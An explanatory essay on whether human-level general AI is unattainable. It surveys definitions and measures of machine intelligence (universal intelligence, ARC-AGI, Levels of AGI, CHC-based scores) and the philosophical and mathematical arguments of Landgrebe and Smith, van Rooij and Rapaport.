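# Machine Intelligence Without Human-Level Generality

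## What would it mean for human-level general intelligence to be unattainable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. OpenAI and several other companies say they aim to build it, and much writing about the future of AI assumes that someone will succeed. Some researchers think no one will, but they disagree about why. Some hold that no machine could have such intelligence, others that engineers have no workable way to build it, and others that the term is too vague to specify something to build.

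None of these views implies that AI is weak or about to stop improving. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997, and biologists now use a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Neither program has general intelligence. What AI could become without general intelligence depends on what "general" means and on which obstacle prevents it.

### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI performs only one task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov. A narrow system can be superhuman at its task and unable to do even a slightly different one. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) points out that a self-driving car could not make a legal chess move if someone held a chessboard up to its camera, and that the best chess program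 could not drive to city hall.

The computer scientist William Rapaport, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), describes an AGI as one system that handles and coordinates most or all of the tasks that narrow programs handle separately. Definitions differ on how capable such a system must be. Google DeepMind requires it to be at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, while OpenAI's charter requires autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system could meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. One critic in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) objects to OpenAI's wording because wages, regulation and institutions determine what counts as valuable.

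Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but the idea goes back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, described an "ultraintelligent machine". Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design an even better machine. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

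People often place these three kinds of AI along a single line. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this the linear model and find it in the work of two influential writers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that narrow AI would become less narrow as engineers refined and combined their methods, until its performance was as flexible as a person's. Bostrom described a machine that starts far below the human baseline, matches a person, later matches all of humanity combined, and finally far surpasses humanity. In both accounts, AI has to reach AGI before it can become superintelligent.

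The picture of progress as a single line, on which an obstacle to AGI blocks everything beyond it, combines two quantities that can vary separately: how well a system performs, and over how wide a range. Musser illustrates the difference in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but could barely put a sentence together. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose criticism Chilson and Schwitzgebel extend, warns against expecting a humanlike machine to appear before a superhuman one. On her account, a system might far surpass people in some domains and stay behind them in others without ever resembling a person, so proof that AGI is unattainable would not settle how capable machines could become.

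### How developers build specialist and general-purpose models

Deep Blue's programmers wrote much of its chess knowledge by hand, but most AI systems now learn from data. A specialist model is trained for one domain. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Its developers at Google DeepMind started with proteins whose shapes laboratories had already determined. They built a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and designed it for this problem. During training, the network receives the sequence of a protein's building blocks and predicts a shape. A training program measures how far the prediction is from the known shape, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Over many repetitions, the average error falls. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*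 (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) attributes AlphaFold's success to this concentration of training and design on one scientific task. AlphaFold cannot hold a conversation or plan an experiment, because its training rewards only predicting protein structures.

A general-purpose model learns from broad data and can be used for many tasks. The main examples are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. In pretraining, the first stage of their training, the model learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, much of it from books and websites. Its parameters are adjusted in the same way as a specialist model's, and no one has to label the data because the correct next word is already in the text. Next-word prediction is also a single task, but according to Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, it differs from other tasks in how much a model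 must learn to do it well, including grammar and considerable knowledge about the world. A pretrained model can therefore do many things that its developers never directly trained it to do.

Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. This works most easily on tasks whose results a computer can score automatically, such as formal proofs or code with tests. Models that use extra computing power to write out intermediate steps before they answer have shown particular improvement in mathematics, coding and science, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey for policymakers. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra model as the product of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, the work of making a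 model act as people intend.

### Three readings of "unattainable"

"AGI is unattainable" can mean that AGI is impossible, impractical or ill-defined, and each claim rules out different machines.

To call AGI **impossible** is to claim that no machine could ever have it, whatever data, hardware or methods people develop. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend this position in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings, which mathematics can model only in part. But they accept that a computer can run a model of mostly correct syntax, and that language models are very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. They rule out a machine that could replace a programmer's judgment in situations unlike anything in its training data.

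AGI is **impractical** if it could exist but nobody can build it with the data, computing power or methods available. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) grants for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so some algorithm for it exists. The paper sets out a proof that finding a humanlike algorithm by learning from samples of human behavior is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. It concludes that a humanlike system is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades. A chess program avoids this difficulty because chess has a fixed board, a limited number of pieces and a few exact rules. A system that becomes good at something without imitating people might avoid it too, since the proof concerns the imitation of human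 behavior.

People disagree about where to draw the line between impossible and impractical. Rapaport objected that an earlier book by Landgrebe and Smith had shown only that AGI was out of reach for current mathematical techniques, not that no other techniques could exist. In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody could ever obtain the equations and exact starting state needed to simulate a brain, though they do not deny that a computer could run the simulation if somebody had them. This is still a claim of impossibility because it covers all future science, so it needs much more support than a claim about the methods of 2026. A new method might put AGI within reach if it is impractical, but not if it is impossible.

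AGI is **ill-defined** if there is no such thing to attain. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that human beings are not general. Ordinary software easily beats Magnus Carlsen, who may be the greatest human chess player in history, and people do not notice most of their own limits because other people share them. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the idea formal by arguing that general intelligence exists only relative to a limit on resources and a chosen distribution of tasks, meaning a list of tasks together with how much each one counts. Two people who weight the tasks differently can agree on every measurement of a machine and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

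This reading leaves the most room for powerful machines. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which is AI that can learn to exceed people at anything people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot. Many readers would call such a system AGI or something beyond it, so rejecting the term does not limit the technology. Rejecting it is also a problem for anyone who calls AGI impossible or impractical, because proving that nobody can build AGI requires a definition of it just as much as announcing that somebody has built it.

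### Where AI stands in December 2026

Some people think AGI already exists, which would settle the question. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era" and said of AGI, "I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived." Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in a 2023 essay that the language models of that time already qualified. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted.

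The evidence for broad ability is still strong. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and has helped solve problems that mathematicians had left open for years. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the AI testing organization ARC Prize, reports the model's results on unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan a route to it. Astra scored 99.9% when its hidden reasoning was preserved from one request to the next, and 62.7% in a more basic setup where it could carry forward only its own visible notes. With the hidden reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

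ARC Prize nonetheless declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. Astra's results on other tests are also less even. AGI Society lists 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, although a low score on a hard test does not by itself put a system below human level. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected instead that no definition of AGI is stable enough for anyone to judge the claim, which is close to the ill-defined reading. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also called the term "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant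 marketing term".

Forecasts differ as much as the verdicts do. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether anyone can grade such predictions, Lee (2026) compares two of them. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Part of the gap comes from LEAP's demanding definition, and part may come from timing, because the panel answered in April and May 2026, before Astra appeared. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that by November some experts were saying superintelligence itself could arrive as soon as 2027.

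### The two questions that follow

If AI never matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, machine intelligence could still take several forms. It might consist of many specialist models, each excellent in its own domain. It might consist of general-purpose models with jagged ability profiles, superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others. Or a group of systems, none of them general, might together cover most of what a person can do.

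The other question is whether a machine must be general to be powerful or dangerous. That depends on which abilities a given result requires, and on whether people or other machines can supply the ones the machine lacks. A person who wants to design a drug or break into a computer network does not need a machine that can also write novels and raise children. The linear model suggests that generality is required, because it places the most capable machines at the far end of the line, past AGI.

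Evidence on both questions comes from narrow systems and general-purpose models, which support different conclusions. AlphaFold shows directly what a narrow system can achieve. Astra's mathematics shows how capable a general-purpose model can become in one field, but its broad training may have contributed to that ability, so a machine trained on mathematics alone might not have done as well.

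## How do AI researchers define and measure intelligence?

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of intelligence, and whether AlphaFold or Astra is more intelligent depends on the definition. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) traces the disagreement to the founders of AI. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1968 that AI was the science of making machines do tasks that require intelligence when people do them. John McCarthy wanted machines that could do tasks they had never seen and that nobody had prepared them for. Deep Blue meets Minsky's description but not McCarthy's, because its programmers had prepared it for chess and it could do nothing else.

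Current definitions of intelligence differ over whether to count skill or learning, which tasks matter, and how to combine many results into one verdict.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for a mathematical measure that would apply to people, dogs, flies and chatbots. They reviewed dozens of informal definitions and summarized what they had in common by defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing its own actions.

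In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The environment might be a coin-guessing game or a game of chess, but the agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because many machines, like the rats that researchers motivate with food, cannot follow spoken instructions.

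The universal intelligence of an agent is the reward it can expect in each possible environment, added up, with simpler environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its universal intelligence, a single number.
- $\mu$ is one environment. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
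- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
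- $\sum$ means that the weighted rewards from all the environments in $E$ are the terms of one sum.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter justify favoring the simple ones with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward people for using it. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next number.

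Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence. It would earn a high reward at chess, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue would do badly in almost all the others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one. That program would lose badly at chess, but it ranks above Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments. AIXI ranks highest; it is a theoretical agent that weighs every computable explanation of its observations and then chooses the best action. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank, but they thought some learning algorithms might compare well with the human brain, because much of it is specialized for processing information from the human senses.

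Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires knowing which of the shorter candidates ever finish running, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this. Legg and Hutter suggested approximating the score by using randomly generated programs as test environments. Legg and Veness (2011) later worked on a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

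The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, a problem that a better approximation would not solve. In the formula, a theoretical computer called the reference machine fixes the language. Switching to another reference machine changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for very complex objects. But $K$ is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Someone could design a reference machine on which a one-bit program describes chess. Chess would then make up half of the total weight, and Deep Blue would outrank agents that learn almost everything except chess. Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change the ranking, but they expected the choice among simple machines to have little effect on how highly intelligent agents rank. In *Bad Universal Priors and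 Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Other critics object to the preference for simplicity. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score comes almost entirely from those at or below 100. Running a hospital would take far more than 100 bits to describe, so doing it well would hardly affect the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for weighting them.

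### Skill-acquisition efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

Universal intelligence places no limits on how an agent works internally, so a designer could raise an agent's score by building in the right answers. Chollet thinks this is a general problem with measuring skill. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a system any level of skill at a fixed task, and that skill is little evidence of how the system would handle a different task. Playing chess well shows that a person is good at learning, because people have to learn the game. Deep Blue's play instead reflects its engineers' ability to learn about chess and write programs.

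François Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. The definition accounts for the scope of tasks, the knowledge the system starts with, the experience it gets, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has already encountered. If two systems reach the same skill at the same tasks, the one that needed less built-in knowledge and less practice is more intelligent by this definition.

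Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI, to apply this idea. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles draw on knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as what an object is, so specialized knowledge should give little advantage. A second version, ARC-AGI-2, is harder to solve just by using large amounts of computing power. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of its private puzzles. In the 2026 competition, four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25%, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

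The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of the games without instructions that Astra played. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs to solve a game the first time they see it. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. A system scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline. The table takes scores for March and July from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for September from ARC Prize, and for December from Faisal. The last column gives results when the test software preserved a model's hidden reasoning between requests.

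| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

When its reasoning was preserved, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games.

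These scores measure a model together with the software around it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol improved when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories, with no change to the model itself. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games with software that has a model write each game's rules as a program and test them against what happens. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available model, and attributes the result to many small design and training choices. Using extra software is legitimate, since a person who took notes would also play better, but comparisons between models are fair only if all of them have the same help.

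The best systems now learn these games more efficiently than people, as measured by the number of actions they take. This does not settle which is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, which also accounts for earlier experience, because the score leaves out the enormous amount of text that a language model learns from before its first game. The score also leaves out computing costs. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

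The puzzles may also be too narrow a sample, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the tests could end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. Some evidence for this comes from Faisal, who reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Modern language models have thousands of times as many parameters, so this model is almost certainly a specialist. Its score was higher than the one that won the 2025 competition, although on a different set of puzzles. ARC Prize plans a fourth version of the test for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

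### Levels of AGI

A single score also hides the difference between doing one thing superbly and doing many things adequately. In "Levels of AGI", Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish these by placing systems on a grid. The rows are levels of performance. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a Competent system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile, a Virtuoso reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Emerging systems rank below Competent ones. The columns separate narrow systems, which have a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones, which cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

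AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, is Virtuoso Narrow AI on this grid. The chatbots of 2024 were only Emerging AGI. A general system must perform at a given level on most tasks to be rated at that level, so a few superhuman abilities do not raise its rating. A model that proved new theorems but performed like a median professional on most other tasks would be rated Competent AGI, and that rating would not reflect its ability to prove theorems.

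Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to having only two columns, narrow and general, and propose five degrees of generality based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "Broad" column between them. With either change, researchers must still decide which tasks to list, because "most tasks" has no exact meaning without a list.

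### A test of human cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper takes tasks from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Psychologists developed the theory over decades by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together in people, and it has shaped most major intelligence tests since the 1990s.

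The definition has ten abilities, each worth 10 points, so a total of 100 means AGI. Many of the tasks are easy for people. One is to remember the gist of a story, and another is to notice what is missing from a picture. Hendrycks and colleagues gave these scores to two general-purpose models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
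| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total of 57 was more than double GPT-4's, but neither model could retain new information from its experience. The models of late 2026 are much more capable, so these totals don't apply to them. A system's profile of scores across abilities is more informative than its total, since another system could also reach 57 with good memory and no mathematical ability.

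Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the way the total combines the abilities. Adding them up lets a strength compensate for a weakness, so a system could score 90 in total with a zero for storing long-term memories. Fourati instead uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, $p$:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

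Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$, and $n$ is the number of abilities. When $p$ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. Lower values of $p$ give low scores more weight. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores. When $p$ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as $p$ falls without limit, it approaches the lowest single score.

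Fourati calculates that GPT-5 scores 58% on the arithmetic mean, one point more than in the original paper, 16% on the geometric mean and 0% on the harmonic mean. Averaging over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1 gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. The drop from 58% comes mainly from GPT-5's zero for storing memories. An exact zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number. A somewhat larger replacement would have given a result above 16%, so that figure means little in itself, but the calculation does show how much the total depends on letting high scores compensate for low ones.

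### How the rule changes the ranking

Three imaginary systems from an online discussion of general intelligence illustrate the problem. Each has scores for three abilities: System A has (10, 10, 10), System B has (20, 20, 5), and System C has (100, 5, 5). The table applies several rules to these scores, including one that treats 10 as human level and gives no credit for scores above that.

| Rule | A (10, 10, 10) | B (20, 20, 5) | C (100, 5, 5) |
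|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10 | 15 | 36.7 |
| Geometric mean | 10 | 12.6 | 13.6 |
| Harmonic mean | 10 | 10 | 7.3 |
| Minimum | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Arithmetic mean, scores capped at 10 | 10 | 8.3 | 6.7 |

C ranks as the most intelligent system by the arithmetic mean and the least intelligent by the harmonic mean. By the minimum score, A ranks first and B and C tie. Capping the scores before taking the arithmetic mean reverses the arithmetic ranking. The test by Hendrycks and colleagues caps mathematics at 10 points, so a model that solves problems no mathematician has solved scores no higher than one that matches a well-educated adult.

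Weights matter as much as the choice of average. Universal intelligence is also a weighted sum, and a specialist can score badly on it because its one strength has little weight. If C's strong ability has a weight of 1% and the other two share the rest equally, its average falls from 36.7 to about 6, below A's 10. Each rule suits a different purpose. The minimum is sensible when one person or machine has to do every part of a job and a failure in any part ruins the whole. If someone else can do the parts that C does badly, C's score of 100 may be more useful than anything A can do.

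### The economic definition

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a definition that uses the labor market to determine which tasks count. In 2005, before OpenAI existed, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people are paid to do.

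A machine could easily meet this definition but not the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, or the reverse. Their test leaves out physical skills and specialized professional knowledge, and they do not offer it as a forecast of automation. A system could score 100 on it and still be a worse surgeon or electrician than a trained person. Another system might outperform people at most paid work but lose points because it cannot follow a musical beat. The word "autonomous" also excludes a system that does excellent work only when an expert checks each step.

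Testing the economic definition requires comparing machines with workers on the tasks that workers do. OpenAI's test for this, GDPval, uses tasks from a range of paid occupations. In an October 2026 article on Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results, EconoTimes notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for the model. A high score on puzzle games does not show that a system can outperform accountants or nurses, so the ARC-AGI-3 results did not test OpenAI's own definition.

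### Are these definitions any use?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a goal for AI research must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and that every popular definition of AGI fails at least one of these requirements. They call universal intelligence and the standard in "Levels of AGI" infeasible because a system that spread finite resources over an unlimited number of tasks would have almost none for each. They consider definitions that refer to human abilities inconsistent because human intelligence is not general. They also argue that OpenAI's definition cannot be assessed because testers would have to keep up with an ever-growing list of tasks.

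Infeasibility is a stronger objection to a goal than to a measure. Engineers compare engines by the share of heat they turn into useful work, even though no engine can convert all of it. Similarly, universal intelligence could rank two agents even if neither came close to the maximum. The objection applies less to "Levels of AGI", because its general column covers a wide but finite range of tasks.

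The complaint about consistency mostly concerns the word "general". Without that word, the test by Hendrycks and colleagues would still give GPT-5 57 points. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the name of a field's goal matters, because believing that people are general could lead researchers to copy people when they could build something more useful. That worry about research priorities is reasonable, but it does not make the measurements wrong.

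Goldfeder and colleagues' objection to the economic definition is harder to answer. A sample of tasks can represent an economy, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to track prices, but the sample needs constant revision, and the people who choose it influence the result. Goldfeder and colleagues would rather measure how quickly a system learns new tasks, which is close to Chollet's approach.

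Comparing machines with people still has practical advantages. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that psychologists have spent over a century working out how to test them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's successor to "Levels of AGI", also starts from a list of human cognitive abilities and criticizes existing tests for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Such comparisons give a score meaning outside the test. For example, the number of moves Astra takes in a game is uninformative until it is compared with the number that people need. Employers and regulators also usually want to know whether a machine could do what a person does.

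Legg and Hutter had reasons to avoid comparing machines with people on intelligence tests. An IQ score only places a person relative to other people, whereas machines can differ from people by many orders of magnitude. Some human tests are also trivial for machines, such as remembering a list of digits. Finally, people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, so a few tests predict a lot about a person, but a machine that passes the same tests may lack abilities that nobody tested.

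"Human level" also depends on which humans take the test. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* collects results from the original ARC puzzles. Two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%, while 1,729 people recruited online for an independent study averaged 64% on the public evaluation set. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers kept a puzzle if at least two of the people who tried it, typically nine or ten, solved it within two attempts. People can therefore collectively solve every puzzle in a set even if no single person could solve them all. A machine that scores 80% might be far better than most people and still fall short of the official human standard.

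## Are there good reasons to think it is unattainable?

The most sweeping argument against AGI is that it is impossible. Landgrebe, an entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher, first argued this at length in their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which they revised in 2025. Van Rooij and colleagues make the weaker claim that AGI is impractical, but they offer a mathematical proof. Other researchers have more ordinary doubts about data, computing power and current methods.

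### Can mathematics describe a mind?

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish between logic systems and complex systems. Equations can fully describe the behavior of a logic system, but only part of the behavior of a complex one. A nuclear reactor in normal operation is a logic system, but it becomes a complex system if it gets out of control. Complex systems exchange energy with their surroundings, react differently in different contexts and evolve, so even the range of states they can be in keeps changing. Every organism is a complex system. A computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model, so faster computers will not help if nobody can produce an adequate model of human intelligence.

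The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs. One die rolled a thousand times averages about 3.5, and so do a thousand dice rolled once each. In symbols, a process is ergodic if

$$\frac{X_1 + X_2 + \dots + X_N}{N} \;\to\; M \quad \text{as } N \text{ grows}$$

- $X_1$, $X_2$ and so on are the values of the process at successive steps of a single run.
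- The left side is the average over the first $N$ steps of that run, which must approach $M$ as the run gets longer.
- $M$ is the average over all possible runs.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters, who studies ergodicity in economics. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is 1.05, an average gain of 5% per round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times their original wealth. The typical growth factor per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95, a loss of about 5%.

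Someone who starts with $100 has four equally likely results after two rounds: $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, yet three of the four are losses. After 100 rounds, the average across all possible players is about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. A few players with enormous winnings pull the average far above what almost everyone else ends up with.

Machine learning also depends on averages. Training reduces a model's average error on a set of examples:

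$$\text{average error} = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n}{n}$$

- $n$ is the number of examples, each of which consists of an input and the correct output.
- $e_1$ is the model's error on the first example, $e_2$ its error on the second, and so on. Each error is a penalty for the difference between the model's output and the correct one.

Developers care about the error on future cases, which they cannot measure in advance. A low training error is good evidence of a low error later only if the future cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition always fails for human behavior, because people and their surroundings keep producing situations unlike earlier ones. If they are right, no sample of past behavior would be adequate, however large.

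The gamble itself weakens this step, because it is non-ergodic but easy to model: a program needs only the two multipliers and a simulated coin. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example is much simpler than a real complex system. Their case therefore rests on a different claim, that human behavior has too few lasting patterns for a machine to learn. When future cases differ from the training examples, learning theory no longer guarantees good performance, but the model can still perform well. A driver who has practiced in only one city has no guarantee of driving well in another, but usually does because the two cities have a lot in common.

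### Neural networks and simulated brains

Some supporters of neural networks answer Landgrebe and Smith with a theorem that a large enough network, even one with a single layer of units between input and output, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. They argue that if intelligent behavior is a function from situations to responses, some network approximates it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem proves only that suitable parameters exist, and that training might never find them. They also doubt that there is a fixed function to approximate, since people face an open and shifting range of situations. They are right that the theorem cannot show that AGI is achievable, but it doesn't support their view either, because it has no bearing on what training can find.

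Another reply draws on the physicist David Deutsch's proposal that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this is a conjecture, and that the simulation would require the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one course of events, so it could not forecast an open environment.

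Brains are difficult to measure, but this matters only to someone who plans to build AGI by copying one in full, and the developers of language models do not work that way. The point about forecasting is less convincing, because a simulated brain would need no more foresight than the original. A person's life is also one course of events, and people hold conversations and learn trades without being able to forecast the world.

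### How good must a model be?

Rapaport's objection that the book rules out only current techniques depends on a distinction between two meanings of "cannot". The epistemic "cannot" means that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modeling complex systems, while the logical "cannot" means that no such method could exist. Showing the latter requires a proof, like Turing's proof that no general method can determine which programs finish running. Rapaport finds no such proof in the first edition. Landgrebe and Smith instead survey existing methods and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Rapaport answers that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus.

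Rapaport also questions whether the model would have to be so good. A self-driving car that caused fewer serious accidents than human drivers would be an improvement. The book's standard for these cars is the reliability of a mathematical proof, which human drivers do not meet either. All models leave things out. In an example Rapaport takes from physicist Frank Wilczek, a balloonist does not need to follow every atom of gas in the balloon and would find the extra information distracting.

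Landgrebe and Smith have denied that they require perfection. They say that mathematics cannot adequately model even a parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error while looking for food. This makes their claim more reasonable but harder to test, because they do not say how accurate an adequate model must be. Some of their more specific predictions have done badly. In their 2022 book, they held that nobody could even begin to collect the data for a neural network that responds appropriately throughout any given conversation. In 2023, Rapaport wrote that ChatGPT arguably did this, although he doubted that it understood what it produced.

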